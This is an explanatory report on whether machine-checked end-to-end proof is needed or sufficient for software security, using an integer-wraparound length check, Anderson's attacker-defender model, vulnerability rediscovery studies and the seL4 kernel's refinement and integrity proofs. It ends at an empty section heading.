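# Is end-to-end proof the only adequate defence against intelligent attackers?

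## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Formal verification uses machine-checked mathematical proof to establish that a program behaves as its designers specified. The usual alternative is testing, in which people run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with what they expected. Testing the common cases does much to make a program reliable in ordinary use, because most users stay close to those cases. Security is harder to achieve because an attacker picks inputs to make the program fail, and can send an unusual input as easily as a normal one.

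Some advocates of verification conclude from this that only a machine-checked proof reaching from the security goal to the running code is enough. They argue that an intelligent attacker will find whatever the defenders left unchecked, so testing and partial checking cannot secure a system.

"Only" and "enough" express separate claims. "Only" means that such a proof is necessary, since nothing weaker will keep the attacker out. "Enough" means that it is sufficient, since the finished proof leaves the attacker no way in. A person can hold either claim without the other. For example, someone might think proof is indispensable and still expect attacks on the hardware underneath it.

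Gernot Heiser, whose research group built seL4, an operating-system kernel with a proof of this kind, stated the first claim early and bluntly. *Your system is secure?* (Heiser, 2007) examined the Common Criteria, the international standard for certifying the security of computer products. At the highest of its seven levels, EAL7, the developer must supply a formal model of the system and prove that the model meets the security requirements, but the link from the model to the actual code still rests partly on testing. Heiser concluded that even a product with an EAL7 certificate must be suspected of flaws, and that "if complete formal verification is possible, it must become a requirement." He had a stake in the answer, because the seL4 proof was nearly finished and his company sold related kernels, but his description of EAL7 does not depend on that.

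Newer statements vary in strength. The essay *Subversion-Resistance for Free from Formal Verification* starts from the premise that an attacker often needs only one vulnerability, while a defender has to anticipate them all. It presents proof as possibly the strongest protection, even against superintelligent systems, provided that people manage to write specifications that block the bad behaviour. *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, by the verification company Galois, looks forward to software that is engineered to be correct instead of endlessly patched. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, makes the more moderate claim that verification removes entire classes of vulnerability and secures large parts of a system but cannot eliminate all risks.

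### A length check that wraps

A small example is enough to introduce most of the vocabulary. A server holds a block of memory *size* bytes long, and a client asks for *length* bytes starting at position *offset*. Before copying anything, the server runs a check that accepts the request if

offset + length ≤ size.

All three numbers are 32-bit unsigned integers, which are whole numbers from 0 to 4,294,967,295 (one less than 2^32). Let size be 1000 and offset 16. A request for 100 bytes gives a sum of 116 and passes. A request for 2000 bytes fails, as it should. Now suppose the client requests 4,294,967,290 bytes. The true sum is 4,294,967,306, which does not fit into 32 bits, so the machine keeps only the remainder after division by 2^32, which is 10. Because 10 is less than 1000, the check accepts a request for over four billion bytes from a 1000-byte block.

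This is not a malfunction, because the C language defines unsigned addition to wrap. The Software Engineering Institute (SEI) explains this in *INT30-C. Ensure that unsigned integer operations do not wrap*, a rule in its secure coding standard for C. SEI rates the mistake as high in severity and likely to be exploitable, because a wrapped number can make a program write past the end of its memory. This is called a buffer overflow, and it can let an attacker run his own code. SEI's real cases include a flaw in iOS 7.1 in which a multiplication wrapped and the system set aside too little memory.

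How likely is a tester to stumble on the bad requests? With offset fixed at 16, the sum wraps only when length is at least 4,294,967,280, which leaves 16 bad lengths out of 2^32. One uniformly random test hits one of them with probability 16/2^32, or about one in 268 million. The chance that a million such tests find at least one is

1 − (1 − 2^−28)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.37%.

Random testing would need about 186 million tests for an even chance of triggering the overflow. An attacker who has read the code doesn't need to sample. He needs the requested size plus 16 to reach 2^32, so he asks for 2^32 − 16 bytes.

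The 0.37% figure depends on holding the offset at 16. If the tester draws the offset at random too, nearly every offset has 1,001 bad lengths instead of 16, but a million tests still have only about a 21% chance of finding a bug that one line of algebra exposes.

The general point is much older than the security argument. Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, considered a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit integers. There are 2^54 possible multiplications, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a negligible fraction of them in its lifetime, but nobody knew in advance which, so every one had to be right. He drew the well-known conclusion that testing can be used to reveal the presence of bugs "but never to show their absence". Dijkstra had in mind users who happened to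 need particular products, whereas an attacker deliberately looks for inputs that the system handles wrongly.

*Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* qualifies his remark: if a function has finitely many inputs, testing every one of them does prove it correct. For the length check with offset and size fixed, that takes 4.3 billion runs, or a few seconds on a machine that does a billion a second. With all three numbers free, there are 2^96 combinations, and the same machine would need about 2.5 trillion years.

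Practitioners also have better methods than uniformly random testing. Fuzzing is automated testing that feeds a program many generated inputs and watches for failures. Fioraldi, Maier and colleagues (2020), in *AFL++*, describe how the widely used fuzzer AFL alters existing test inputs and keeps those that reach new parts of the program. One of its standard alterations is to substitute values that often cause trouble, such as −1. Stored in 32 bits, −1 has the same pattern as 4,294,967,295, one of the 16 bad lengths, so a fuzzer aimed at this check would probably supply a fatal request almost at once.

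It is less certain to detect the error, because the check does not crash when it accepts a bad request; any crash comes later, in the code that copies the bytes. Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod (2026), in *Escaping the Quicksand*, observe that when the only specification is in prose, testers must work out the expected results by hand or rely on implicit standards such as the absence of crashes. A program that returned the wrong bytes without crashing would meet that standard.

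### From tests to proof

A specification is a precise statement, in logic, of what a program must or must not do. The online essay *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety* defines it as "simply a formula in a predetermined logic", and for the length check the formula is short:

for all offset, length and size from 0 to 2^32 − 1, the check accepts if and only if offset + length ≤ size,

where the plus sign now means ordinary addition, with no limit on the size of the result. The code above violates this, and the request for 4,294,967,290 bytes is a counterexample.

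For comparisons of this kind, SEI recommends moving a term across the inequality, so that the program subtracts instead of adding. The new check accepts if offset ≤ size and length ≤ size − offset. Without the first condition, an offset of 2000 would make size − offset wrap to 4,294,966,296, and almost any length would pass.

A proof that the repaired check meets the specification needs two cases. If offset is greater than size, the true sum is also greater than size, and the check correctly refuses. If offset is at most size, the subtraction cannot wrap, and length ≤ size − offset is the same condition as offset + length ≤ size. These two cases cover all 2^96 combinations. A formal proof is an argument like this one, written in a notation strict enough for a program to check every step. People write long ones in proof assistants such as Isabelle, Rocq or Lean. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026),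 which describes a pipeline for checking security code that AI agents write, ranks a proof obligation that the prover discharges above a published test vector, because the proof guarantees the code for all inputs and the test vector covers only its own.

A function this small does not need a handwritten proof. An automatic solver can search for any values on which the code and the specification disagree. It finds a counterexample for the original check and proves that none exists for the repaired one, so the repaired check meets its specification for every input.

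Bounded checking, also called bounded model checking, unrolls each loop a fixed number of times, *n*, and passes the result to a solver. If the solver finds no violation, the program is safe up to *n* repetitions. *Software Verification with CPAchecker 3.0* (2024), the guide to one such tool, states that the verdict is then "true" only if *n* repetitions exhaust every loop, and otherwise "unknown". *CBMC* (2023), on a bounded checker for C, includes a small program whose bug is missed with a bound of one but found with a bound of two. Other bugs can require a far larger bound. If the server adds every accepted length to a 32-bit running total, and the block is 1000 bytes, the total cannot wrap before request number 4,294,968. A checker with a bound of 100 will miss this overflow, but a client can trigger it by sending enough requests.

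### The caller's mistake

Suppose the repaired check has its proof, and consider the code that calls it. The caller stores the size of each request as a 64-bit number, but the check takes 32-bit numbers, so the caller cuts the value down to fit. A client asks for 4,294,967,306 bytes. Cutting that to 32 bits leaves 10. The check correctly accepts 10 bytes at offset 16, and the copying code, which still holds the 64-bit original, reads four billion bytes past the end of the block. The theorem about the check is as true as before, and the program has its old hole back. (SEI's *Integers (INT)* has a separate rule, INT31-C, against conversions that lose data. Had the caller cut down the size of the block instead, the error would have been harmless to security: the server would merely refuse some legitimate requests.)

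The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for a security claim to hold. The entry *trusted computing base (TCB)* in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines it as all the protection mechanisms, in hardware, firmware and software, that together enforce a security policy. For the server, that includes the check, its caller, the copying code, the compiler, the operating system and the processor. The verification boundary separates the code that a machine-checked proof covers from whatever people trust without one. Here the boundary enclosed only the check, and the mistake was just outside it.

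Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, writes that verification takes a kernel *out of* the trusted computing base, because its users need only trust mathematics and the proof's assumptions. This report uses the term more broadly. A proved component stays in the base because the security claim still depends on it, but it is on the safe side of the boundary.

### Four ways to be incomplete

Assurance can be incomplete over inputs, meaning that the defenders examined some requests and not others. Random tests, fuzzers and bounded checkers all leave this gap, though its size varies, and Dijkstra's remark is about this gap.

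A proof can leave out properties that matter for security. The proof of the length check shows that accepted requests stay inside the block, but not that the client has any right to the bytes there. If positions 500 to 600 hold another user's password, a request for them is within bounds, and the check will always accept it. The specification also doesn't cover timing, so a server whose response times depend on a secret could satisfy it and still leak that secret.

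A proof is incomplete over components when it covers one part of a system but not another part joined to it, such as the code that calls it. A defect may then come from how the parts interact, even if neither is wrong on its own. For example, a caller that cuts numbers to 32 bits causes no problem if all later code uses the shortened values.

The last kind runs vertically, through the layers from source code to compiled machine code to hardware. The original, faulty check is correct if integers have no upper limit, because the code and its specification are then the same formula. Dijkstra anticipated this too. He wrote that if a proof assumes perfect arithmetic, we should not be surprised when the program fails on an imperfect machine, and that the remedy is to list the properties of the machine on which the proof relies. These properties vary between machines. One of SEI's examples is a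 length check that does its addition in a wider integer type. The check works only on machines where that type is wider than the one that holds memory sizes.

An end-to-end proof is meant to close some of these gaps. Any formal proof covers all inputs that its model admits. *Subversion-Resistance for Free from Formal Verification* uses "end-to-end" for a proof that also covers the connections between components, so a mistake like the caller's would make the proof fail. Most writers also take the term to cover layers of the system, though how many layers has changed. In 2007 Heiser described a kernel verification as "complete" although it would stop at C and assembly code, and he conceded that this left an "uncomfortable level of trust" in the compiler. By 2026 he reported that the proofs for the same kernel reached the compiled binary, though the processor still had to be trusted.

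The term "end-to-end" guarantees least about which properties are proved, because an end-to-end proof covers only stated goals. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar line by separating three gaps. In an evaluation gap, a program breaks its stated requirements and the checks miss it. A requirement gap lies between those requirements and what people actually want, and a model gap lies between the assumed environment and the real one. A sound proof closes the evaluation gap, but the paper argues that nobody can generally certify the other two as closed in an open and changing world.

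In that scheme, incompleteness over inputs belongs to the evaluation gap, and incompleteness over properties belongs to the requirement gap. Unproved components and layers fall mostly into the model gap, because they enter a proof only as assumptions. Extending the proof to the caller or the compiler turns an assumption into a theorem, which narrows that gap. From here on, "end-to-end proof" means a connected chain of formal proofs from a stated goal down to the code that runs, relative to a list of assumptions that is never empty.

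## The argument, premise by premise

The argument grew out of a problem the US Air Force faced in the early 1970s, when it wanted single computers to serve people with different security clearances, including some with none. Until then it had mostly protected its computers by giving all the users of a machine the same clearance and guarding the doors. On a shared machine, a hostile user would already be inside with a legitimate account, and on many systems he could write and run his own programs.

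In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, James P. Anderson (1972) set out an expert panel's answer. The panel wanted a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, devices or other programs against a list of what the program's user may do. The mechanism had to be tamper-proof, impossible to bypass, and small enough for "analysis and tests, the completeness of which can be assured". In the second volume, Anderson equated being small enough with being capable of proof.

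The panel compared the Air Force's existing software with these requirements. GCOS III, a Honeywell operating system, had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely, and most of it ran with the hardware's memory checks suspended. The panel also doubted the value of "tiger teams", groups that attack a system with its owner's permission. Every team it knew of had broken in, but James Anderson wrote that if one failed, people could conclude only that the system's security was unknown.

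Roger Schell, the officer who had managed the study for the Air Force, took part in several such attacks. *Computer Security* (Schell, 1979) describes his team's attack on Multics, which had the best security design of any system they had met. A user could change a request after Multics had approved it but before Multics carried it out. Honeywell, the manufacturer, corrected every flaw the team reported, but the corrections introduced a new flaw, which the team used to break into the corrected version. The team also planted a trap door of fewer than ten instructions among 100,000, which Honeywell could not find even after learning that it existed and how it worked.

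Schell concluded that finding and patching holes is an unbalanced game of wits, because the designer has to find every hole and the enemy needs only one. He wanted a security kernel instead, a small body of software and hardware that controls all access to information and follows a mathematical model. Researchers had proved that a kernel following the model exactly will prevent any compromise, whatever programs run on it. He therefore called the design "penetration-proof", even against attacks its designers had never thought of. An evaluator would still have to verify that the code followed the model.

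That last step stayed informal for a long time. The Orange Book, the US Defense Department's 1983 criteria for evaluating computer security, left proof of source code to some class beyond A1, its highest. A1 required a formal specification of the design and formal methods to verify it, but no security features beyond those of the class below. The Common Criteria left the same gap at EAL7, as Heiser complained in 2007. He presumed the gap was there because code proofs were thought infeasible. Even a separation kernel, which only divides a machine into fixed compartments, has perhaps 4,000 lines of code, and that was huge for a formal proof.

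### Five premises

With the history stripped away, the argument has five premises:

1. Attackers choose their inputs.
2. One reachable flaw is enough for them.
3. Any behaviour that nobody has examined may hide a flaw.
4. If it does, attackers will find it.
5. A complete proof leaves no flaw to find.

The first four are meant to show that complete proof is necessary, and the fifth that it is sufficient.

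Ross Anderson (no relation to the panel's author) and Roger Needham created the best-known image of the attacker who chooses inputs. In *Programming Satan's Computer* (1995), they say that the designer of a protocol for an open network has to assume a machine that gives subtly wrong answers on purpose and at the worst moment. One of their examples is a protocol published by Dorothy Denning and Giovanni Sacco in 1981. Alice signs a fresh encryption key and the time, encrypts the result so that only Bob can read it, and sends it to him. The signed part does not mention Bob, so he can decrypt the message, encrypt the signed part again for Charlie, and pose as Alice. Noise on the line would never produce that message. But nobody published the flaw for more than a decade, which counts somewhat against the claim that attackers find whatever flaws exist.

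The premise that one flaw is enough depends on where the flaw is. A hypervisor is the software that lets many customers' virtual machines share one physical computer. Jason Nieh, Ronghui Gu and their students at Columbia University built SeKVM, a modified version of the widely used hypervisor KVM, and proved that it keeps virtual machines isolated from one another. Eurasia Review, in *The First Hacker-Resistant Cloud Software System*, introduced the 2021 work with the remark that even if a hypervisor is 99% correct, a hacker can still get in through the other 1%. The Columbia team did not prove every line, however. They moved the parts of KVM that enforce security into a small core and verified the core. Nieh compared the rest to drywall, which can crack without endangering the house.

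Klein, Murray and colleagues reason the same way in *Provable Security* about systems built on seL4. They assume that an untrusted component will do everything it can to subvert the system, and they rely on the proved kernel to limit what it can do, so nobody has to prove anything about the component's code. Their example is a network router with fewer than 1,500 lines of trusted code besides the kernel, and on the order of a million lines of legacy code. An attacker who finds a flaw in the legacy code gains only what the kernel already allowed that code to do. A single reachable flaw is therefore enough to subvert the system only if it is in the trusted part. This makes the claim that proof is necessary much more modest, since most of the code needs no proof, although somebody still has to prove that the confinement works.

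The word "may" in the third premise matters because software can be free of flaws without a proof. The repaired length check, for example, was correct before anyone wrote out its two cases, but nobody knew that it was. The older texts are mostly about this knowledge. The 1972 panel wrote that without complete analysis there is no basis for *certifying* a system, and Heiser wrote that people must *suspect* an EAL7 product of flaws. Klein and colleagues say that part of the value of a proof is "to know when you are done". The claim that proof is necessary can therefore mean either that an unproved system will fall to an intelligent attacker or that nobody can be certain it won't. The second claim is much easier to defend, but a buyer who can accept a small, well-estimated risk may not care about it.

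### Who claims that proof is enough

Schell came closest to asserting sufficiency outright, and his position had not softened by 2013. At a security conference that year, he argued from the audience that the techniques of the 1980s had produced bug-free software, and that a system evaluated to a high enough level should never need a security patch. His examples were BLACKER, an A1 system, and Multics, which had been evaluated two classes lower, at B2. One of the panellists, who had worked on another A1 project, replied in Cryptosmith's *The “Bug-Free Software” fallacy* (2013). He wrote that he had used a Multics system at Honeywell that did receive updates, and that a colleague had told him in the early 1990s that BLACKER had passed its evaluation but was not safe to deploy. He argued that people who call such software bug-free really mean that they could not patch it, and that they protect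 it with guards, procedures and restricted connections instead.

Neither man had strong evidence. The story about BLACKER is hearsay, and an update to Multics might not have been a security fix. Schell's side pointed to a Multics system that the National Security Agency (NSA) had run unpatched for years. But that example shows only that no compromise had been demonstrated, and Schell himself wrote in 1979 that the absence of demonstrated compromise is "absolutely not a demonstration of security". Neither an A1 nor a B2 evaluation involved a proof of the code, so their disagreement cannot show what an end-to-end proof would achieve.

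The people who later proved code correct claimed less. Klein and colleagues wrote that absolute security will never be available. They had verified that the seL4 kernel follows its specification, but they stressed that this alone does not make it secure, because the specification might permit something that looks harmless but breaks a security goal. When they compared the specification with the standard rules for access control, they found two such violations. In one, a program with read-only permission over a thread could turn it into permission to write. Both mistakes were in the specification, so the verified code contained them too. The team simplified the kernel's interface to remove them, and adapting the existing proof took less than a week of one person's work.

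Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects*, trace much of the disagreement to the word "secure". It can mean that a system withstands the attacks that people actually carry out over some period, every possible attack, or every attack by an adversary with specified powers. A proof can establish only the last, and strictly only for a mathematical model of the system, but the public tends to take "secure" to mean safe from every possible attack. In February 2018 Google listed over 8,300 pages that mentioned seL4 alongside words such as "unhackable" or "bug free", although the project explained in its own FAQ why its proofs don't guarantee this.

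Murray and van Oorschot's comparison of proof with fuzzing also bears on whether proof is necessary. Fuzzing gives a guarantee too, on the assumption that the program in use will never reach a state it did not reach during fuzzing. For any sizeable program that assumption is almost certainly false. A proof's assumptions about the hardware, the attacker and the model may also be false, but people can write them down and examine them one by one. On this view proof is better than testing because its assumptions are more believable, which is a weaker claim than saying that proof is necessary or that it is sufficient.

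### Paddy and Brian

The remaining premise, that attackers will find the flaw, is an empirical claim, and a rough calculation shows what it depends on. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Ross Anderson imagined a large product such as Windows 2000 with a million bugs, each appearing on average once in a billion hours of testing. Paddy, who works for the Irish Republican Army, has a day job and can test for 1,000 hours a year. Brian, who defends the British Army's computers, has the source code, dozens of PhDs and the equivalent of 10 million hours of testing a year.

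If a bug takes M hours to find on average, each hour of testing has a chance of about 1/M of exposing it. The chance of missing it for T hours in a row is (1 − 1/M)^T, which for large M is very nearly exp(−T/M). So the chance that someone has found a given bug after T hours is

1 − exp(−T/M).

Paddy's chance of finding any particular bug in a year is one in a million, but there are a million bugs, so he can expect to find one. For Brian, T/M is 0.01, so he finds about 10,000 bugs, and the chance that Paddy's bug is among them is about 1%.

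Anderson printed 100,000 bugs and 10%, which are ten times what his inputs give. The printed figures would be about right if Brian had 100 million hours, so a zero probably went missing. The error understates Anderson's case, because the correct figures are worse for Brian. Anderson also wrote that Brian will find the bug after ten years, by which time Paddy will have nine more. With the stated inputs, Brian's chance of finding it within ten years is only 9.5%, and even with the printed figures it is 63%.

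Brian's work barely reduces Paddy's chance of success. If nobody defended the system, Paddy would have a 63.2% chance of finding at least one usable bug in the year (he would find one on average, but might find none). After Brian's ten million hours of work, Paddy still has a 62.8% chance of finding at least one bug that Brian doesn't know about.

This changes if Brian tests enough. Let N be the number of bugs, A the attacker's hours and D the defender's. As long as A is much smaller than M, the attacker can expect to hold about

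N × (A/M) × exp(−D/M)

bugs that the defender has missed. The attacker's hours enter as a plain multiple and the defender's as an exponent. While D is far below M, the exponential stays close to 1 and the defender achieves almost nothing. To halve Paddy's stock, Brian would need 693 million hours, 69 times his budget. Beyond that the exponent starts to favour him. Every further billion hours divides Paddy's stock by 2.7, and Paddy has to work 2.7 times as long to make up for it.

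Suppose then that both sides multiply their effort by the same factor, by hiring people or by using AI tools that search for bugs:

| Both budgets multiplied by | Bugs Paddy finds in a year | Chance that Brian has found a given bug | Paddy's bugs that Brian has missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1% | 0.99 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.5% | 9.0 |
| 100 | 100 | 63% | 37 |
| 500 | 500 | 99.3% | 3.4 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 99.995% | 0.05 |

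At first the extra effort helps Paddy, whose stock of usable bugs peaks when Brian's hours equal M and then falls sharply. Anderson concluded that even a moderately resourced attacker can break anything large and complex. In his model, this holds when the defender's testing time is small compared with M, but not when the defender can test for several times M.

Ross Anderson himself considered three ways around the argument. First, perhaps only 1% of the bugs matter for security. Paddy would then need 100 helpers to find one such bug a year, but their 100,000 hours would still be only a hundredth of Brian's. Second, one repair might remove many bugs at once, as a new compiler might if half of the security bugs were stack overflows (a kind of buffer overflow). Third, the defenders could make the security-critical part small enough that they could find all its bugs, which was the 1972 panel's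 idea.

If a core has ten flaws, each of which takes a million hours to find on average, then each flaw has a chance of exp(−10), about one in 22,000, of surviving Brian's ten million hours of testing. The chance that at least one survives is about one in 2,200. On these figures, testing alone would make a small core very safe, but they rest on the weak assumption that all the flaws are about equally easy to find. A single flaw with a mean time of a billion hours would survive Brian's year with 99% probability. Anderson had a different, commercial worry, that a minimal trusted core makes applications harder to write, while platform vendors depend on attracting developers.

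### Whether attackers find what defenders miss

The calculation assumes that both sides search independently and blindly, drawing tests from the same very large pool. This assumption favours testing. Suppose that Brian tests a finished system for ten million hours and sees no failure. If the system failed more than three times per ten million hours on average, the probability of seeing no failure in that time would be below 5%. So he can be fairly confident that the failure rate is lower than that, which gives Paddy at most a 0.03% chance of finding a failure in a thousand hours. Under this assumption, James Anderson's verdict that the security state is unknown after a failed attack would be much too pessimistic.

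It becomes reasonable once the attacker works from the code instead of sampling, as with the length check. In the same way, cryptographers have recovered a private key by steering a computation into an arithmetic error that random inputs practically never trigger. Finding no flaws with one kind of search is weak evidence that another kind will find none. Schell similarly reported from experience that new penetrators tend to find new holes after earlier teams have found all they could. Much of the argument's force therefore comes from the first premise, that attackers choose their inputs.

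Defenders can read code too, and if both sides use the same methods on the same suspicious places, they will find the same vulnerabilities more often than if their discoveries were independent. Two studies from 2017 estimated how often different people find the same vulnerability. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, examined about 200 exploits for vulnerabilities that had been unknown to the software's makers. It estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7% of a stockpile of such vulnerabilities within a year, and that an exploit lasts 6.9 years on average. *Taking Stock*, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, looked for duplicate reports among more than 4,300 vulnerabilities, mostly in browsers and mobile software, and estimated that 15 to 20% of vulnerabilities are rediscovered within a year.

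In the formula, these rates put T/M between about 0.06 and 0.22 a year, compared with 0.01 for Brian. Real searches overlap considerably more than Anderson's inputs imply, and his mistaken 10% lies between the two studies' rates. The rates probably differ because RAND's exploits came from a stock that its owners kept secret, whereas duplicate reports are concentrated in popular products that many people search. At either rate, most of what an attacker holds is still usable a year later, which supports Anderson's pessimism about finding and patching.

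Both samples consist of vulnerabilities that somebody had already found, so they cannot show how many flaws nobody ever finds, or that attackers find *whatever* was left unchecked. In Anderson's model, Paddy almost certainly misses any particular bug, but he succeeds because there are a million of them. The premise that an attacker will find a flaw is sound for a system that has very many, but doubtful for a system that has only one. Advocates of complete proof usually claim that an attacker will find even a single flaw, and they need that claim to hold for small, heavily tested systems, which are also the easiest to prove.

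How many flaws remain depends on whether finding and fixing them depletes the supply. Eric Rescorla studied this in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2004), using public vulnerability records for several operating systems. He could not rule out that people keep finding bugs in a given piece of software at a constant rate for years, in which case patching would barely reduce the attacker's supply. This does not show that the supply is endless. If patching removes 1% of the bugs each year, the rate of discovery falls by about 1% a year, and a decline that slow would be very hard to see in a few years of noisy records.

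Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter had a longer and cleaner record, seven and a half years of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers pay unusual attention to security. In *Milk or Wine* (2006) they separated the vulnerabilities that were in the code at the start from those introduced later, and found strong statistical evidence that people reported fewer of the original ones over time. So bugs can run out, at least in code that careful people maintain and mostly leave alone. But they run out slowly. The original vulnerabilities had a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years, and this figure could only rise as people found more of them. The developers also introduced new vulnerabilities while they were fixing old ones, and 38% of all those reported came from newer code.

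## seL4: a kernel proved from specification to machine code

The 1972 panel wanted a core small enough to analyse completely, but the evaluation schemes that followed stopped short of proving its code. seL4 is the best-documented attempt at such a proof. Gerwin Klein, Gernot Heiser and their colleagues at NICTA, an Australian research institute, completed the first proof of seL4's C code in 2009, and they and others have since extended the proof.

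A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs in the processor's privileged mode. Nothing protects the rest of the machine from privileged code, so one bug in the kernel can do arbitrary damage. Mainstream kernels such as Linux have millions of lines of code. A microkernel keeps only the functions that need privilege, such as switching between programs, passing messages and dividing up memory, and leaves file systems, networking and device drivers to ordinary programs. Klein's *Correct OS kernel?* reports 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code in the first verified version of the seL4 microkernel.

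A program on seL4 can act on something only by presenting a capability, a token that names an object and the holder's rights over it. The kernel stores these tokens where programs cannot alter them. An attacker who takes over a web server therefore gets the web server's capabilities and no others. But if the kernel ever accepts a capability it should reject, the attacker may get into every other component, however well written those components are.

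### From specification to C code

The 2009 proof, carried out in the proof assistant Isabelle, connects three descriptions of the kernel. The abstract specification defines what every system call does but not how the kernel does it. The executable specification adds data structures and algorithms. The lowest-level description is the C code, with a formal account of what each C construct does to memory, byte by byte.

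The scheduler, which chooses the next thread of execution to run, looks different at each level. In the abstract specification, it picks any thread that is ready to run, or an idle thread. In the executable specification, it searches queues of threads, highest priority first. The C code does the same search with arrays, pointers and linked lists.

A concrete description refines an abstract one if

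behaviours(concrete) ⊆ behaviours(abstract),

that is, if the concrete system never does anything that the abstract one could not have done. Nobody can check this by listing behaviours, because there are far too many. Heiser's group used forward simulation, which reduces the problem to single steps. They chose a relation R between concrete states s and abstract states σ, meaning roughly that σ is a correct summary of s. Then they proved, for every kind of step:

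if R(s, σ) holds and the concrete system can move from s to s′, then the abstract system can move from σ to some σ′ for which R(s′, σ′) holds.

If the two systems start in related states, this gives each concrete step in turn a matching abstract step, through a run of any length. States related by R must also have the same externally visible parts, so the two runs look the same from outside.

Suppose, for simplicity, that threads 1, 2 and 3 are ready to run, that thread 2 has the highest priority, and that R requires the queues to hold exactly the ready threads. The concrete scheduler picks thread 2. The abstract scheduler may pick any of the three, including thread 2, so the states still match. Now suppose that another operation blocks thread 4 but leaves it in its queue. The queues no longer hold exactly the ready threads, so R fails and the proof fails at that step. The programmers would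 find the mistake even if no test had made the scheduler pick thread 4.

To show that every step preserves R, the team needed invariants, which are facts that hold before and after every kernel operation (for example, that no list loops back on itself when it shouldn't). Any operation could corrupt any list, so they had to prove each invariant for the whole kernel. Proving the invariants took 80% of the effort in the proof that the executable specification refines the abstract one. A second proof showed that the C code refines the executable specification. Refinement is transitive, so the C code also refines the abstract specification.

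Refinement makes later proofs much easier. Let P be the set of acceptable behaviours, such as those in which a blocked thread never runs. If behaviours(abstract) ⊆ P and behaviours(C code) ⊆ behaviours(abstract), then behaviours(C code) ⊆ P. The abstract scheduler chooses only from the ready threads or the idle thread, so it is easy to see that it never runs a blocked one. The same is then true of the C code, with no further reasoning about its pointers. The argument works for any property that can be checked one run at a time, including every statement of the form "if this holds before the call, that holds after it".

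The inclusion holds in only one direction, so the kernel need not do everything the abstract specification allows. Because the abstract scheduler may always choose the idle thread, a kernel that idled forever would satisfy the scheduling part of that specification. The actual C code can't do this because it also refines the executable specification, which fixes the order in which threads run. But the example shows how little a correctness theorem may guarantee if its specification is loose.

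The proof holds even when attackers choose their inputs, because its model lets a user program make any system call and change any memory it can access in any way. If the assumptions hold, nobody can inject code into the kernel, overflow its buffers or crash it with malformed arguments, and a wrapped length check like the one in the first section would have made the proof fail.

Even so, the proof "does not mean that seL4 is secure for all purposes", as Heiser's group put it, because security depends on what people use the kernel for and on the whole system, including the humans in it.

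### From C code to machine code

The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, gcc, translated the C code correctly. Verifying a compiler would remove this assumption, and other researchers have verified one. Sewell, Myreen and Klein (2013), in *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel*, instead kept gcc and checked its output. With this method, called translation validation, the proof covers one particular binary, so each new build needs a new check.

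Sewell and colleagues started from the bytes of the compiled kernel. A tool derives a logical description of what the machine code does, using a formal model of the Arm processor that researchers at Cambridge had tested extensively against real chips. Automatic solvers then look for a proof that the machine code refines the C code. The method handled output from an unmodified gcc 4.5.1 at its first level of optimisation, and most of the kernel at the second.

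The check guards against compiler bugs and also against two other problems that Sewell and Myreen (2013) pointed out in *Translation Validation for seL4*: the formal account of C might be wrong, or the C standard might be too weak. If the team had misread the standard and gcc's developers had not, the source as formalised would not match the binary, and the solvers would fail to prove that it did.

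This last link is somewhat weaker than the others. Sewell and colleagues left out the assembly routines and the special memory accesses that control hardware. The result also depends on two automatic solvers, Z3 and SONOLAR, which are bigger and harder to trust than Isabelle's small checking core. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) acknowledged that the result is therefore not, strictly speaking, an end-to-end theorem in Isabelle, although it fits together logically with the theorems proved there. In *Formal Replay of Translation Validation for Highly Optimised C*, Sewell (2014) tried to repeat the check inside Isabelle and had the theory he needed, but his worked example was incomplete.

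### Integrity

Functional correctness guarantees that the kernel enforces the rules in its specification, but not that those rules keep programs apart. The team addressed this question with separate theorems about the specification, which refinement carries down to the code.

Sewell, Winwood and colleagues, in *seL4 Enforces Integrity*, began with a policy. A running system can contain hundreds of thousands of capabilities, so they grouped objects under a few labels, usually one for each component, and described the policy P as a set of triples (a, right, b), meaning that component a holds that right over component b. Let auth(s) be the set of all such triples that are true in kernel state s, and let u be the component now running. Suppose that auth(s) ⊆ P and that P is well-formed for u. Then for every kernel call that takes s to s′:

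- auth(s′) ⊆ P (authority confinement);
- if any object x differs between s and s′, then P permits u to make that change (integrity).

The first line means that nobody can gain rights beyond the policy, and the second means that nobody can alter anything without the right to do so. Both hold for one call. The policy still bounds all authority after that call, so both hold for the next one too.

"Well-formed" covers the conditions on how people set the system up. The component u must have full rights over itself but not complete control over any other component, since separating them would then be pointless. If u can exchange capabilities with another component through messages, the two must count as one. Interrupts can arrive while u is running, so P must let u send a message to any component that an interrupt could notify. At the time, seL4 had a shortcut for calling a service in another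 program, which gave the caller so much authority that the two programs had to share a label. If a designer had used it between components that distrust each other, the integrity theorem would not have applied between them.

The team's running example was a secure access controller, which connects one terminal to either of two networks, such as top secret and secret, and must never let information pass between them. A copy of Linux, with about a million lines of code, does the routing, and each copy can access only one network. When the user switches networks, a router manager destroys that copy and starts a new one. Klein's *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems* puts the manager at about 2,000 lines of C. The policy is well-formed for the router, so the theorem limits what the router can do even if an attacker controls every instruction in it. The policy is not well-formed for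 the manager, because the manager needs access to both networks. Somebody has to verify the manager separately, since a bug there could join the networks without contradicting any theorem about the kernel.

A system must also start in a state that fits the policy. Writing the start-up code by hand is tedious and error-prone, so the team designed a language, capDL, in which developers describe the intended distribution of capabilities. An initialiser then sets up the system to match. The team proved that it does so, but a developer can still describe the wrong distribution.

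### Confidentiality

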